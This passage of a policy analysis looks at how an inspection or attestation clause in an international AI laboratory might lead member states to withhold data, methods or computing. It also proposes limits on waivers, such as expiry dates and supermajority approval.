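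The main objection is that members will contribute less. A government that fears the authority's questions can keep its best data at home and send something harmless. Thurnherr makes a similar point about companies, which may withhold information from a national institute that shares it too widely and has no power to demand it. Japan could likewise choose not to offer data without breaking any rule or facing a penalty.

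The size of this effect depends on what the clause requires. If Japan's texts are like the earlier component, which was worth 4 units to its owner but would lose its owner 5 if opened, Japan stays away. If the authority requires only a scan on Japanese computers, and Japan's expected loss from that is 0.5, Japan gains 3.5 and contributes. A strict clause is therefore much easier to accept when it comes with narrow checking methods. It would still drive away some owners, particularly those whose secret is short and easy to remember, like France's.

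The harm from losing such a contribution depends on what the laboratory can use instead. If a published post-training method is nearly as good as the French one, the laboratory should let France leave. A computing centre that supplies a third of the laboratory's chips would be harder to replace. Members would be tempted to waive the rule for whoever supplies the largest share, much as NASA accepted the Russian module despite its known shortcomings.

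Norway would know this, and might refuse attestation because it expects a waiver. The laboratory can weaken that expectation by arranging a substitute in advance, such as an option to rent computing time elsewhere, even though Abecassis and colleagues would rather avoid computers outside the membership. It could also require any waiver to have an expiry date and a published reason, and to be approved by a two-thirds majority of the members, with the component's owner excluded from the vote.
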